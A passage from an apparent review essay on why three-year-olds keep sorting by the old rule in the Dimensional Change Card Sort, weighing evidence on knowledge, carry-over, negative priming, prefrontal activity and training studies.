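The top and bottom rows of the table come from different children in different laboratories, but success still depends on the column and hardly at all on the row. Morton and Munakata found the same pattern in six-year-olds with a task about tone of voice.

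A conflict question may mislead children. When an adult asks where the *red* trucks go in the shape game, a child could reasonably suppose that the adult mentioned red because color matters. This is a fair concern when the game switches from color to shape, but less of one when the new game is color, because "the red truck" is then an ordinary way to refer to a truck whose color matters. The wording of the question also does not explain why the same children make the same mistake with a card.

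The matched tests suggest that children's performance depends on how hard the test is, rather than on whether they have to state the rule or follow it. But the tests don't explain why conflict is so hard for children. They may lack inhibition, as Kirkham and her coauthors think, or they may hold the rule too weakly.

### Questions without the target cards

A later experiment casts doubt on children's answers to the easy questions too. *When seeing is knowing* (Buss and Spencer, 2012) tested children's knowledge of the new rules with and without the target cards available. Children who failed at sorting used the cards to answer correctly, but guessed when the cards were unavailable. With two trays, they would be right about half the time by guessing.

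This goes further than the conflict questions did. The old feature was no longer there to see or hear, so a competing feature in the question can't explain the difficulty. The children could no longer see the answer. Buss and Spencer conclude that there might be no dissociation between knowing the rule and using it, since the children who misuse it may not know it.

Their dynamic field model gives a reason to expect guessing. In its worked example, a younger child in the shape game gets an input of 1.2 for a rabbit on the left, just over the 1.1 needed to affect the choice of tray. The target card supplies 1.0 of that, so only 0.2 remains without it. The input for a rabbit on the right, where red rabbits went in the color game, is 0.6. Neither reaches 1.1, so the model has no basis for choosing a tray. The numbers are invented and would leave an older child guessing as well, so they only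 illustrate how much a target card can contribute.

The guessing shows that the child has not memorized the trays, but it is weaker evidence that the child doesn't know what to sort by. If someone covers the labels on a filing cabinet, a clerk who files letters by surname may have no idea which drawer is for M, but still know to file by surname. A child might likewise understand that things of the same shape go together now, without remembering which tray has the rabbit.

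Three-year-olds can certainly learn which tray is which when they have to. In their review of the evidence, Buss and Spencer (2014) describe several versions of the task in which target cards were absent for some or all of the time:

- Towse and colleagues had children sort into trays with no target cards at all.
- Perner and Lang replaced the target cards with cartoon characters, each of whom "wanted" things with a certain feature.
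- Mack (2007) took the target cards away only while the experimenter explained the new rules.

Three-year-olds had little trouble switching in the first two versions, and less trouble than usual in the third. With bare trays or cartoon characters, they had no matching picture to look for, so they must have remembered something about where things went. Since most three-year-olds fail the standard task, many of the children who switched here would presumably have failed with target cards in view.

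Children manage without target cards from the start, yet they guess when a researcher takes the cards away for a question. This may be because children learn which tray is which only if they need to. They have to remember where the rabbits go when the trays are bare, but not when they can see a rabbit on the left. Mack's result fits this idea, because children who can't look at the cards during the explanation have to rely on the experimenter's words. If the idea is right, children who learned the new rules with bare trays should also answer knowledge questions correctly with bare trays, even if they later fail when target cards appear.

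### Judging a puppet

Another way to find out what children know is to let someone else do the sorting. Zelazo and colleagues distinguish between failing to control a response and failing to represent a problem correctly. As an example of uncontrolled responses, they mention patients with frontal damage who, when asked to draw a circle, sometimes draw dozens, as if they couldn't stop the movement. Their example of a faulty representation is Duncker's 1945 work, in which people had trouble using objects to solve a problem because they kept thinking of them only in terms of their usual functions.

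If three-year-olds are like the patients who draw circles, they should be able to spot someone else's mistake, because they don't have to hold back a movement of their own. Jacques, Zelazo, Kirkham and Semcesen tested this in 1999 by having children watch a puppet do the card-sorting task. Three-year-olds who had trouble switching failed to notice when the puppet kept sorting by the old rule, and said it was wrong when it switched correctly. Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) add that a child will "correct" the puppet after it puts a card in the right place.

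The children's objections to the puppet's correct sorting are more informative than their approval of its mistakes, because a child who wanted to be nice to the puppet, or who said yes to everything, would have approved of both. These children judged fairly consistently by the old rule.

Jacques and her coauthors concluded that three-year-olds can't yet represent the rules properly or reflect on them. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, as Diamond and Kirkham pointed out in 2001. A child who is still attending to color will expect the puppet to sort by color and think it has made a mistake when it doesn't. The study is strong evidence against the idea that children know the right tray but can't stop themselves from reaching for the wrong one. It doesn't show whether they have trouble with the rules or with attention.

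The puppet was also sorting conflict cards. By the standard of equal conflict, judging the puppet is therefore a hard test of knowledge, like a question about red trucks, and children fail both. A useful comparison would be a puppet that sorts cards matching only one target. If three-year-olds caught its mistakes, this would show that they understand what it means to judge someone else by the new rule, and that they misjudge only when the two rules conflict. Another complication is that children who have already sorted the cards themselves might judge the puppet by whether it sorts as they did.

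### Extra pictures beside the card

In two experiments, Jordan and Morton gave three-year-olds help that agreed with the new rule, such as patches of the right color beside the card. The children used the new rule significantly better with this help.

Jordan and Morton stress that, even with the extra pictures, the child still had to choose between two pairs of rules, describe the card in a new way and shift attention from one dimension to the other. If three-year-olds could not do one of these things, a few patches of color should not have enabled them to switch. The researchers concluded that part of the difficulty comes from how much conflict the child has to resolve.

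This is good evidence against any theory that three-year-olds completely lack the required ability, but it is less helpful for deciding how much they know. A blue truck with blue patches on both sides is mostly blue, and a child who ignored the rule might put it with the blue target because they look more alike. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the same pictures on children who have not heard the new rule. If those children also sorted by color, the pictures alone would explain the improvement.

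An experimenter can help children without changing the cards. According to Buss and Spencer (2014), Deák, Ray and Pick (2004) found that three-year-olds did better after the switch if the experimenter told them to wait and think about the rules before sorting a card. This prompt doesn't tell a child where rabbits go, so the improvement has to come from something the child already had, either a memory of the rules or the sorting instruction they had just heard.

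### What each interpretation can explain

The view that children fully know the rule fits the evidence poorly if the supposed obstacle is a movement, but much better if it is attention. A pull toward the old feature would affect sorting a card, answering a question about red trucks and judging a puppet, and extra pictures would weaken that pull. Even so, this view has to accept that the child's knowledge fails in almost every situation that requires a decision. It is then hard to say what "fully" means, except that the knowledge would be there if nothing interfered.

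The children's guessing is a worse problem for the attention account. According to that account, the target cards pull children back toward the old feature, so questions about the new rule should be at least as easy without the cards. But the children who failed at sorting found the questions harder without them. Defenders could answer that these children know which feature to sort by and have only forgotten which cards go in which tray.

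Some of the naming results support that answer, since children in the Boston experiment kept naming the new feature without another hint. But most of these children also sorted correctly, so the results don't show that a child can know the criterion and disregard it. The benefit of naming is also in doubt, because Müller, Zelazo and their coauthors failed to reproduce it in experiments published in 2008, as Buss and Spencer (2014) point out. If children in those experiments named the right feature of a card and then sorted that card by the other feature, that would be a real gap between knowledge and action.

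The opposite view, that failing children know only what they can see on the cards, easily explains the guessing, as well as why the standard questions are so easy and why performance falls sharply when two target cards match. It may also apply to the older children whose answers Munakata and her coauthors timed, since they too could see the target cards, and the slower group could have answered accurately by matching.

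However, this view is too strong as a claim about what three-year-olds can do. It can't explain how they switch when the trays are bare, with no target cards to guide them. It also has trouble explaining why they improve after being told to think, though this is a weaker objection because the experimenter repeats the rules before every card. The view is more plausible as a claim about the standard task, in which children may never memorize the new rule because the target cards make that unnecessary.

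Partial knowledge fits the widest range of results. A weakly held rule would be enough for simple questions and for cards that match one target, but not for conflict cards, conflict questions or a puppet sorting conflict cards. A little outside help, such as patches of color, could then be enough for children to succeed. But this account also has trouble explaining why some children guess when asked about rabbits with no target cards in view. In its usual version, a weak rule fails because something competes with it, and here there is no obvious competitor. Munakata and her coauthors would have to add that some children hold the rule so weakly that they need the cards even for an easy question. They could well be right, but unless they specify in advance how weak is too weak, the account will fit any pattern of answers.

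So far, the best description seems to be that these children partly know the new rule, which can mean that they know only some of it or that they know it weakly. A three-year-old may know that the game is now about shape but not remember which tray is for rabbits. Or the child may know where rabbits go but not realize that this settles where a *red* rabbit goes. The standard question can't distinguish these children from each other or from a child who is only matching pictures.

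None of the three views alone explains the direction of the mistakes. A child who did not know the new rule at all could put cards in either tray and would get about half of them right. Three-year-olds who fail instead get nearly every card wrong by sorting as the old rule requires. Something from the first game therefore still affects how they sort in the second, whatever else they may lack.

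## What carries over from the first game to the second?

A three-year-old who keeps sorting by color in the shape game must be carrying something over from the color game, because the same child would almost certainly have sorted by shape if shape had come first. It could be a movement (such as reaching to the right whenever a red rabbit appears), a link between a particular card and a tray, a rule such as "red goes on the right," or a general tendency to sort by color. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by changing the cards between the two games.

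### What each view predicts

Suppose a child has sorted red rabbits and blue boats by color and must now sort by shape.

- If the child is stuck on a movement or a particular card, any new card should solve the problem, because the child has never put it anywhere.
- If the child is stuck on a specific rule about red or blue, the trouble should last as long as the cards are red and blue, even if they show new shapes.
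- If the child is stuck on color as a whole dimension, the child should go on sorting by color even when the colors and the shapes are both new.
- If the child learned to ignore rabbits and boats during the color game, the trouble should last as long as the cards show rabbits and boats, even in new colors.

The original CCC theory and Morton and Munakata's network both predict trouble with specific rules. In the network, a latent bias links particular colors to particular trays. Perner and Lang suggested that children may have trouble with what they ignored.

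It is harder to tell what the attention account predicts. Kirkham and her coauthors wrote that children's attention gets stuck on "a particular dimension," but they also expected children to succeed once the old colors were gone, which would make sense if attention were stuck on red and blue rather than on color in general. The redescription account makes no clear prediction, though new cards ought to help, because a child who has never seen a card has no old description of it to give up.

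### One card, two trays

In Study 2 of their 2003 monograph, Zelazo and colleagues checked whether three-year-olds can sort the same card in two ways. They gave 16 children a card that was half green and half blue (or, in a second round, one that showed both a car and a flower). In the green game the card went in one tray, and in the blue game in the other. Of the 12 children who sorted correctly in the first game, 11 also did so in the second. These children had already put the same card in the other tray several times, so a link between a card and a tray, or a habit of reaching toward one tray, can't be a great obstacle.

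Another experiment also used a single card, but the two games concerned different dimensions. A child might have a green car to sort, with a green flower above one tray and a yellow car above the other. The experimenter said where the card went in "the green game" and where it went in "the car game," so the child had only two rules to remember. Most children still failed to switch. Their results did not differ significantly from those of children who did the standard task, but the comparison was weak because it began with 48 children in three groups and 13 of them failed the first game.

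The third experiment compared the two kinds of rules directly, with 12 children in each of four groups. Children did much better when both games used the same dimension than when the second game used a different one.

Zelazo and colleagues call this strong evidence against inhibition accounts, because a child with weak inhibition should have gotten stuck on green in the first of these experiments. The result does count against the idea that attention sticks to a single feature. But if attention sticks to color as a whole, children should switch easily from the green game to the blue game, and they did.

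### Changing the colors, the shapes or both

Study 3 tested whether children get stuck on a whole dimension, such as color. The experimenters gave each of 98 children, aged 41 months on average, one of three versions of the task. In the Partial Change version, a child who had sorted red and blue rabbits and boats by color then had to sort red and blue flowers and cars by shape. In the Total Change version, the flowers and cars were yellow and green. The third version kept the same cards throughout. In every version, the experimenter took down the target cards between games and put up the ones for the next game.

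In the second game, children sorted an average of 2.0 out of five cards correctly with the same cards, 2.7 with Partial Change and 4.1 with Total Change. Only Total Change was significantly easier than the others. Many children in Partial Change therefore applied their old rules about red and blue to pictures they had never seen, which rules out a habit tied to particular cards. But most children stopped sorting by color when Total Change introduced new colors, as we would expect if they were stuck on specific rules.

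Study 4 added the Negative Priming version, in which the shapes stay the same and only the colors change. It also used younger children, with an average age of 38 months, and eight cards in each game. There were 105 children across six versions. The table is written as if color came first, and it gives results for the children who passed the first game.

| Version | Colors in the shape game | Shapes in the shape game | Children who switched |
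|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same | Same | Fewer than a third |
| Partial Change | Same | New | About half |
| Total Change | New | New | Nearly two-thirds |
| Negative Priming | New | Same | Fewer than a third |

Unlike in the other study, the experimenters in Study 3 told children whether they were sorting correctly in the first game. This feedback probably did little to increase perseveration, though the researchers worried that it might have. About half the children passed the Partial Change version in both studies, and *A meta-analysis of the Dimensional Change Card Sort* found that feedback in the first game did not predict switching.

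Most children do not seem to be stuck on color in general, but the Total Change results don't completely rule out a whole-dimension explanation. In Study 3, 21% of the children in that version kept sorting by the old dimension, although none of the old colors or shapes remained. Zelazo and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would replace one of the dimensions, for example by using a game with color and shape, then one with shape and number.

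A study of attention that used a different task also counts against the idea that perseverating children fix too firmly on a dimension. In *Sustained selective attention predicts flexible switching in preschoolers*, Benitez, Vales and colleagues (2017) showed 56 children sets of three figures and asked which of two was most like the third. In the first two sets, only one choice matched, and it matched in the same dimension both times. In the next ten, one choice matched in color and the other in shape, and the experimenter never mentioned either dimension. Children who switched in the card-sorting task were more likely than those who perseverated to keep choosing by the dimension that had worked at the start.

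Benitez and colleagues suggest that children need stable attention to stay with a new dimension, and that perseverating children have less of it. That would fit Munakata's view that these children hold the new rule too weakly. It fits less easily with how consistently they follow the old rule, since a child whose attention wandered between color and shape should get some answers right and others wrong. The switchers were also about five months older on average, though age did not significantly predict how long children stayed with a dimension in the picture task.

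### Features the child has learned to ignore

The Negative Priming version is named after an effect that psychologists first studied in adults, who respond more slowly to something they have just had to ignore. In one test, adults see color names printed in ink of a different color and have to name the ink color. If the word "blue" appears in yellow ink, they must ignore the word and say "yellow." If the next word is "orange" in blue ink, they take longer than usual to say "blue."

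One explanation is that ignoring the word "blue" suppresses the idea of blue, and the suppression takes time to wear off. Another is that blue ink reminds people of the previous word, which they had marked as something to ignore. In card sorting, a child who sorts red rabbits by color has to ignore that they are rabbits. If rabbits are then hard to attend to, the child will have trouble in the shape game even when the rabbits are green.

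Lasting activation of the old rules can't explain why children fail when the cards change from red and blue to green and yellow, because the old rules don't apply to the new colors. These failures also contradict Kirkham and her coauthors' expectation that children would succeed once the old colors were gone. But negative priming can't explain why half the children fail in the Partial Change version, because the shapes they ignored are gone. Zelazo and colleagues therefore included both processes in their revised theory.

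The evidence for negative priming was fairly weak in this experiment, since the difference between the Negative Priming and Total Change versions just missed significance (p < .06). The failures were also less uniform than in the standard version, where 75% of the children sorted at least seven of the eight cards by the old dimension. Only 38% did so in the Negative Priming version, and many of the others must have sorted some cards each way.

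In a second experiment in Study 4, with 87 children, the Negative Priming version was this time significantly harder than the Total Change version. Another version used first-game cards that were identical to the target cards. A child might put red boats with a red boat and blue rabbits with a blue rabbit, so sorting by shape would put each card in the same tray as sorting by color. When the colors then changed, children did significantly better than in the ordinary Negative Priming version. This suggests that children suppress the other dimension only when it competes with the one they are using.

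The same result also shows that novelty can't be the whole explanation, though it may add to the difficulty. Zelazo and colleagues raise the possibility that, because new things attract attention, the new colors in the Negative Priming version might distract children from shape, while the new shapes in the Partial Change version might help them. But the colors were also new in the version that began with identical cards, and children did well in it.

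Perner and Lang had already suggested that children suppress the other dimension only when it competes. If so, the usual second game should be easier when the cards in the first game have no competing shape. In one version of Study 4, children first sorted plain red and blue squares, then ordinary conflict cards. About half switched, significantly more than in the standard version but far from all. The target cards still showed a rabbit and a boat during the color game, so the children may have had some shape to ignore.

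When the first game used cards identical to the targets and the second used ordinary conflict cards in the same colors and shapes, about two-thirds of the children passed. But in a 1995 master's thesis, Jacques found that about two-thirds failed nearly the same task. Her procedure differed in that the experimenter named both features of every card, and children kept playing the first game until they had sorted five cards in a row correctly. The idea that suppression requires competition remains uncertain until someone finds out which result is typical.

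Tipper and coworkers (1989) generally found no negative priming in seven-year-olds on the color-word test, though adults showed it clearly. It would be odd for three-year-olds to show more of it than seven-year-olds. Zelazo and colleagues suggest that the effect may appear earlier in simpler tasks, and Tipper and a colleague later found it in younger children with a less complicated task. *The Role of Negative Priming in Preschoolers’ Flexible Rule Use*, which reports four experiments by Müller, Dick and colleagues, found that the effect in card sorting decreased between the ages of three and five. If the effect seen in adults grows with age while the one in card sorting shrinks, they may be different effects.

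Buss and Spencer's dynamic field model offers an explanation that doesn't require children to suppress anything. The color game leaves a trace linking rabbits to the tray that is wrong in the second game, and that trace remains when the rabbits turn green. When the first game uses cards identical to the targets, the trace links them to the correct tray and helps instead.

The model can explain the other versions in the same way. With Partial Change, the traces for red and blue match the target cards and strengthen the tendency to sort by color. With Total Change, none of the traces applies to the new cards. One process can therefore account for results that the revised CCC theory explains with two. This makes the model attractive, although Buss and Spencer developed it after these results were known.

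### Color and shape on separate parts of a card

If children carry over only a rule such as "red goes on the right," it shouldn't matter whether the red is on the rabbit or beside it. The monograph and later studies differ on whether this matters.

The third experiment in Study 2 included cards with a patch of color on one side and a shape on the other. Children who had to change dimensions did no better with these than with ordinary cards. But Diamond and her coauthors saw the rate of switching roughly double when they separated the features, and Kloo and Perner also found a clear benefit.

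The monograph's null result is weak evidence because only 12 children sorted each kind of card. Even a doubling of the switching rate, from 3 of 12 with ordinary cards to 6 of 12 with separated ones, would have been far from statistically significant.

The meta-analysis largely settles the question in favor of a benefit. Across the studies it combined, switching rates were higher when the features were separated, and children benefited most when the features were fully apart. Zelazo, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had also led the work that found no benefit.

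How a child sees the card must therefore matter, as well as which rules apply to it. This favors the attention and redescription accounts over the original CCC theory. When the red is a separate patch, a child may find it easier to look away from it, or may not have to think of a rabbit as a red thing. The benefit of separating color from shape doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

Other results from the meta-analysis are also hard to explain by rules alone. Making the new dimension less noticeable went with lower rates of switching, just as making it more noticeable went with higher ones. In both cases older children still did better, so a helpful or unhelpful picture does not remove the effect of age. On the standard task, the meta-analysis found four independent predictors of switching:

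- the child's age;
- how the experimenter labeled the cards;
- whether the introduction to the second game emphasized the conflict;
- the number of cards in the first game.

Practice and task format did not predict switching. Benitez and colleagues, citing the meta-analysis, give overall success rates of 41% at age three and 88% at age five. These rates are more reliable than any single laboratory's, because rates vary so much between laboratories.

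### How little it takes, and how long it lasts

The effect of the number of cards suggests that the carry-over builds up with practice, but children perseverate even after sorting a single card, and they may not need to sort any. Moriguchi and colleagues reported in 2007 that children who had only watched an adult sort by one rule went on to use that rule when they were supposed to use another.

These children had made no movements of their own to repeat, so this is further evidence against a motor habit. It is also a problem for Morton and Munakata's network, which forms its bias by sorting. To account for this, the network would have to learn from watching almost as it learns from sorting. The children might also have thought the adult was showing them how to play, and so trusted the demonstration over the instruction. That would be reasonable for a small child, but it can't explain why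 children perseverate after sorting cards themselves.

The carryover can last surprisingly long. In *Stuck in the moment*, Garcia and Dick (2013) gave the task to 62 bilingual children in Miami, aged three to five, and returned either a week or a month later. On the second visit, the children played only the second game, with the same cards in the same place, and the researchers repeated the rule before every card.

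| Time between visits | Failed on the first visit | Failed again on the second |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 12 of 31 | 9 of 12 |
| One month | 17 of 31 | 11 of 17 |

Altogether, 20 of the 29 children who had failed (about 70%) failed again. None of the children who had passed failed later. The improvement after a month was statistically significant, but only six children improved, and they were also a month older.

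Garcia and Dick did not include a comparison group of children who first played at the second visit. But three-year-olds almost always sort correctly in the first game they play, whichever dimension it uses, so nearly all of the returning children should have passed if nothing had lasted from the first visit. By then, though, they had used the old rule in both games, for about sixteen cards, so the result doesn't show that a single short game would have such a lasting effect.

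Zelazo and colleagues had suggested that three-year-olds might be able to use both sets of rules if they played the two games in very different contexts, such as on different days. Playing on different days is evidently not enough, at least when the cards and the place stay the same.

The month-long delay makes it unlikely that children perseverate because the old rule is still active in their minds or because their attention has stayed on a feature such as color. Seeing the old cards again must bring something back from memory. Garcia and Dick suggest that people store an object, a task and an action together, so that seeing the object again also retrieves the task and the action. They also note that adults can show negative priming after a month, so the children may have been retrieving an old instruction to ignore something.

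Munakata's distinction between active and latent memory fits this result well, because a latent bias can outlast any ongoing activity. The traces in the dynamic field model could also last that long if they decay slowly enough. The attention account can explain the result only if it adds a lasting memory that draws the child's attention back to color whenever the cards reappear. Much of what carries over would then be something the child has learned about these cards, so "inertia" would be a misleading name for it.

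## Do children outgrow the error through brain maturation or through learning?

By the age of five, most children can overcome whatever they carry over from the first game. Their brains may mature until they can switch, or they may learn something that makes switching easier. Learning changes the brain too, so the disagreement is about what drives the change. If it is maturation, children should become able to switch at about the same age regardless of their experience, and a few minutes of training should make little difference. If it is learning, the right experience should help a three-year-old to switch.

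The most obvious evidence for maturation is that older children did better in the 2015 meta-analysis, whether the new feature was easy or hard to notice. But a five-year-old has had two more years than a three-year-old to learn words, play games and follow instructions, so age alone can't separate maturation from learning.

Comparisons between countries give some reason to think experience matters. McCraw and colleagues cite a study in which children from the lowest socioeconomic groups in a South African sample did better on executive function tests than children from the highest group in an Australian one. They also cite research finding that executive function developed faster in Hong Kong adolescents than in British ones, although adults in the two places did equally well. A fixed biological timetable doesn't obviously explain either result. But these groups differ in so many ways that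 the comparisons don't show which experiences matter.

### Frontal activity in children who switch

Adults with damage to the front of the brain often perseverate, so psychologists have long suspected that three-year-olds perseverate because their prefrontal cortex is immature. Moriguchi and Hiraki's 2009 paper *Neural origin of cognitive shifting in young children* compared brain activity in 15 three-year-olds, 11 five-year-olds and 10 adults during the card-sorting task. It used near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light into the head and measures how much comes back. This shows changes in blood oxygen, which rises in active areas. Children don't have to lie still in a scanner, but as *Prefrontal cortex and executive function in young children* explains, the method locates activity less precisely than a scanner and is less sensitive to deeper areas.

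The children played four rounds, each with new cards. For comparison, they put blank cards into a separate tray, which involved similar movements but no rule. Moriguchi and Hiraki counted a three-year-old as perseverating if the child sorted every card in the second game by the old rule in at least one round. Six of the 15 three-year-olds did.

The nine children who switched, like the five-year-olds and the adults, showed activity in the lower lateral part of the prefrontal cortex, on both the left and the right, in both games. The six who perseverated showed no significant increase as a group. On the right side, six of the nine switchers had significant activity in both games, but none of the six perseverators did (p < .03).

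The difference between the groups was already present in the first game. Moriguchi and Hiraki suggest that this part of the brain has to be "prepared" before the rule changes. That would fit Munakata's view that some children hold any rule more strongly, including the first one. But every child played the four rounds in the same order. Children who had switched from color to shape had to switch back to color at the start of the next round, while children who had stuck with color did not, so some of the activity in the first game may have come from switching.

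Moriguchi and Hiraki say they don't know why the perseverators' prefrontal cortex was less active, but they think its circuits may not have fully formed. They later followed children from age three to four, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) summarize the results in *A Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Examination of the Neural Correlates of Cognitive Shifting*. Children who sorted well had activity on the right side at three and on both sides at four. Those who sorted poorly had no significant activity at three but some on the left at four. The children seem to follow a similar path at different speeds, as one would expect from maturation, but a year of learning could also explain the changes.

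Li and colleagues' own experiment complicates the link between frontal activity and switching. They tested 49 Chinese preschoolers, and the 20 they classed as perseverators showed prefrontal activity in both games. These children were about five on average, and a child had to sort all 36 cards correctly over three rounds to count as a switcher, so many of the "perseverators" would probably have passed the usual test. Still, the result suggests that an active prefrontal cortex isn't enough for reliable switching.

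### The same children on an easier version

If three-year-olds fail because their frontal cortex can't yet support switching rules, it should show little activity even when they switch successfully on an easier task. Buss and Spencer tested this in *Changes in frontal and posterior cortical activity underlie the early emergence* with 40 children aged 40 to 56 months. In the easier version, the first game used cards identical to the target cards, and conflict cards appeared only in the second game. Each child did both the easier and the harder version many times over two visits.

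Children who failed the standard version did much better on the easier one. While they perseverated, an area of their left frontal cortex was less active than in children who switched, in line with Moriguchi and Hiraki's result. But the same area became significantly more active when these children switched correctly in the easier version.

Buss and Spencer had predicted this from their dynamic field model. In the easier version, the first game leaves traces that support the new rule. The parts of the model that represent colors and shapes therefore send a stronger signal to the frontal units for "color" and "shape," which send more activity back. If children's brains work this way, the frontal cortex becomes active partly because the child is doing well at the task. Weak frontal activity could then be both a cause and a result of perseverating.

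The measurements are less secure than this reasoning. Only 14 children who failed the standard version provided usable data for the area in question. The researchers tested about two dozen points on the head, and at the usual .05 threshold, about one would give a positive result by chance. The result is more credible because it appeared at the same point that had separated the two groups, and because the model had predicted it in advance.

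This is decent evidence that three-year-olds can activate their frontal cortex when the task gives them enough support. It doesn't rule out maturation, because the connections between the frontal cortex and areas farther back could still be maturing. Buss and Spencer suggest that children strengthen these connections by learning words for colors and shapes. But they turn a "young" model into an "old" one by changing eight numbers by hand, so their simulations would give the same results if the connections strengthened through maturation alone.

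### Teaching three-year-olds to switch

Training studies are a more direct test, because researchers can randomly choose which children get a particular experience. The simplest training is to correct children when they sort a card wrongly. *Preschoolers learn to switch with causally related feedback* (van Bers, Visser and Raijmakers, 2014) describes two earlier studies of this method. In Bohlman and Fenson (2005), children switched while an experimenter was correcting them, but did no better on the ordinary task immediately afterward. In Espinet, Anderson and Zelazo (2013), correction alone did not help the next day, but correction combined with practice in reflecting on the rules did.

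Van Bers and her coauthors got longer-lasting results with a touch screen. A correctly sorted card moved to its tray and turned over, while an incorrectly sorted one moved but didn't turn over, as if the computer had stopped working, and the experimenter showed the child where it belonged. Children received this feedback only in the second game of their first task. They repeated the task with new cards and no feedback five minutes later, and again after a week.

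In the first experiment, with 56 three-year-olds, the trained children were more likely to pass on all three occasions. Across the three tasks, they sorted at least five of six cards correctly in 73% of their second games, compared with 30% for untrained children. In a second experiment, with 51 children, the figures were similar, at 64% and 27%. The researchers left out many children who failed the first game of any task (17 in one experiment and 29 in the other), so the results may not apply to less attentive three-year-olds.

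A child could pass after correction without using the new rule. Since every card is a conflict card, a child who put red things with blue and blue things with red would give the same answers as one who sorted by shape. In a third experiment, van Bers and her coauthors checked for this by adding cards identical to the targets. A child who reversed the color rule would have put a red frog with the blue snail, but nearly all the children put it with the red frog. In this experiment, 73% of trained children and 38% of untrained children passed.

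These children had practiced the same switch between color and shape that they were tested on a week later. In *Cognitive flexibility training has direct and near transfer effects*, van Bers, van Schijndel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained children to switch from color to number and tested them a week later on switching from shape to size. The published test statistics imply that 15 of 26 trained children passed the later test in one experiment, compared with 7 of 25 untrained children. In the other experiment, 18 of 35 trained children passed, compared with 5 of 27 untrained children.

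The strongest evidence for learning is that feedback on only six cards helped children with different rules a week later. Many three-year-olds evidently have brains mature enough to switch rules, at least after a little teaching. But almost half of the trained children still failed, so the training did not bring the group up to the level of typical five-year-olds. It may have worked mainly for children who were already close to switching.

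It is unclear why this feedback worked when earlier attempts had not. In 2014, van Bers and her coauthors attributed its success to the card not turning over, which seemed to be a direct response to what the child had done. But in the 2020 experiments, wrongly sorted cards apparently turned over like the others, and the training still worked.

Other researchers have tried to teach the skill without correcting children's sorting. In *Dual Routes to Cognitive Flexibility* (2013), a study of 47 children, Ramscar and his coworkers used a card-labeling task to teach three-year-olds about the rules and the two games. The trained children then passed the card-sorting task at more than three times the rate of the others.

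Ramscar and his coworkers don't conclude that the training made children better at resolving conflict. *Two routes to cognitive flexibility*, an earlier paper by Ramscar, Dye and colleagues, argues that children under four can learn which response belongs in which situation but can't yet choose between competing responses on the spot. Once a child has learned that shape matters in the shape game, there is less conflict left to resolve. On this view, a three-year-old can learn to pass the task while still lacking an ability that most five-year-olds have. A trained three-year-old and an untrained five-year-old might succeed for different reasons, in which case training studies would not tell us how children normally outgrow the error.

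### A memory game with colors

In 2015, Perone and his coworkers used the dynamic field model to design an experience that didn't involve sorting. Three-year-olds played a memory game in which they turned over cards to find pairs of the same color. All the cards had the same shape. The children then did the standard task, sorting first by shape and then by color.

The model implied that seeing many colors would raise activity for color in general and so help children switch to it. This worked for color, but a similar game with shapes did not help children switch from color to shape. The shapes were all rounded figures that differed only in how tall or wide they were, and the researchers suspected that they were too alike to leave strong memories. Perone, Plebanek and colleagues, in *Empirical Tests of a Brain-Based Model of Executive Function Development*, followed this up with three more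 groups:

| Before the card-sorting task | Children who passed |
|---|---|
| No memory game | 7 of 18 |
| Colors, with the word "color" | 14 of 18 |
| Similar shapes, with the word "shape" | 8 of 18 |
| More distinct shapes, with the word "shape," played twice | 13 of 18 |
| Colors, without the word "color" | 14 of 18 |
| Colors unlike those in the sorting task, without the word "color" | 14 of 18 |

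The children in the last group saw reds and oranges in the memory game and then had to sort blues and greens, so they can't have benefited from knowing the particular colors. They seem to have become more ready to attend to color as a dimension. The result also counts against Zelazo and his coauthors' earlier suggestion that three-year-olds have no grasp of color as a dimension.

The groups are small, and the researchers compared all three new groups with the same 18 children from the 2015 study. If one fewer child had passed after playing with distinct shapes, that result would not have been significant. The comparison children also didn't play a game first, so some of the benefit could have come from warming up with the experimenter. This is less likely because the children who played with similar shapes had the same warm-up, and their game didn't help.

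The children did the card-sorting task right after the game, so the experiment shows that experience can shift attention for a few minutes. It doesn't show whether many such experiences add up to lasting development. Neither does Bardikoff and Sabbagh's 2021 finding that practice in combining colors and shapes helps three-year-olds switch.

Experience can also alter the brain activity that people cite as evidence for maturation. In *Teaching others rule-use improves executive function and prefrontal activations in young children*, Moriguchi and his coworkers trained children by having them teach the rules to a doll or puppet. The children's sorting improved and their prefrontal activity increased. Under either explanation, then, we would expect stronger prefrontal activity in children who switch.

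### Naming colors and shapes at two and a half

McCraw and her coauthors looked for signs of learning long before children can switch rules. They followed 20 children from 30 to 54 months of age. At both ages, they measured brain activity over the frontal, temporal and parietal areas on both sides of the head while the children did several tasks. These included naming colors and shapes, matching objects by one feature, and pressing a left or right button for a cat or dog that sometimes appeared on the wrong side.

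Activity in the left frontal cortex while the children named colors and shapes at 30 months predicted their executive function (EF) at 54 months, including how well they sorted cards. McCraw and her coauthors conclude that they have identified "the first learning mechanism involved in the development of EF."

Twenty children is a small sample for this conclusion. In a sample of this size, a correlation has to reach about .44 to be significant at the usual level, and even a correlation of .50 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to .8. Many combinations of task and brain area might also have predicted later sorting, which makes it more likely that one would do so by chance. All the children were White and from the same area. McCraw and her coauthors discuss the small sample and how far the findings apply to other children.

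Lowery, Nikam and Buss found something similar, which gives the result some support, although their study came from the same laboratory. But the children's skill at naming did not predict their sorting in that study. This fits poorly with a theory about learning words, since one would expect the children who had learned the words best to benefit most.

A larger sample would make the prediction more precise, but it wouldn't show that learning was responsible. A child whose frontal cortex was maturing early might show more activity when naming colors at two and a half, and also switch sooner at four. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to teach color and shape words to randomly chosen children, then see whether they switch earlier than the rest. Since Perone and his coworkers' memory game worked without the word "color," it would also be worth giving another group equal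 experience with colors and shapes without the words.

### Is the new ability a general one?

If maturation gives children a general ability to control their actions, they should improve on many tasks together. Statistical studies of executive function partly support this. According to McCraw and her coauthors, young children's scores on different tasks tend to reflect a single underlying factor, which later divides into two and eventually into the three found in adults (inhibition, working memory and switching). They caution that the results depend on which tasks and scores researchers choose.

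Card sorting fits this pattern only loosely. In a 2020 study, van Bers and her coauthors gave 32 three-year-olds three other tests and repeated them a week later. In one, children had to find two different ways to group four toys. Another was a version of the day-night task. In the third, children had to remember which pots on a turntable still hid stickers.

| Correlation with card sorting | First session | A week later |
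|---|---|---|
| Grouping toys | .43 | .25 |
| Day-night task | .21 | .22 |
| Finding stickers | .37 | .33 |

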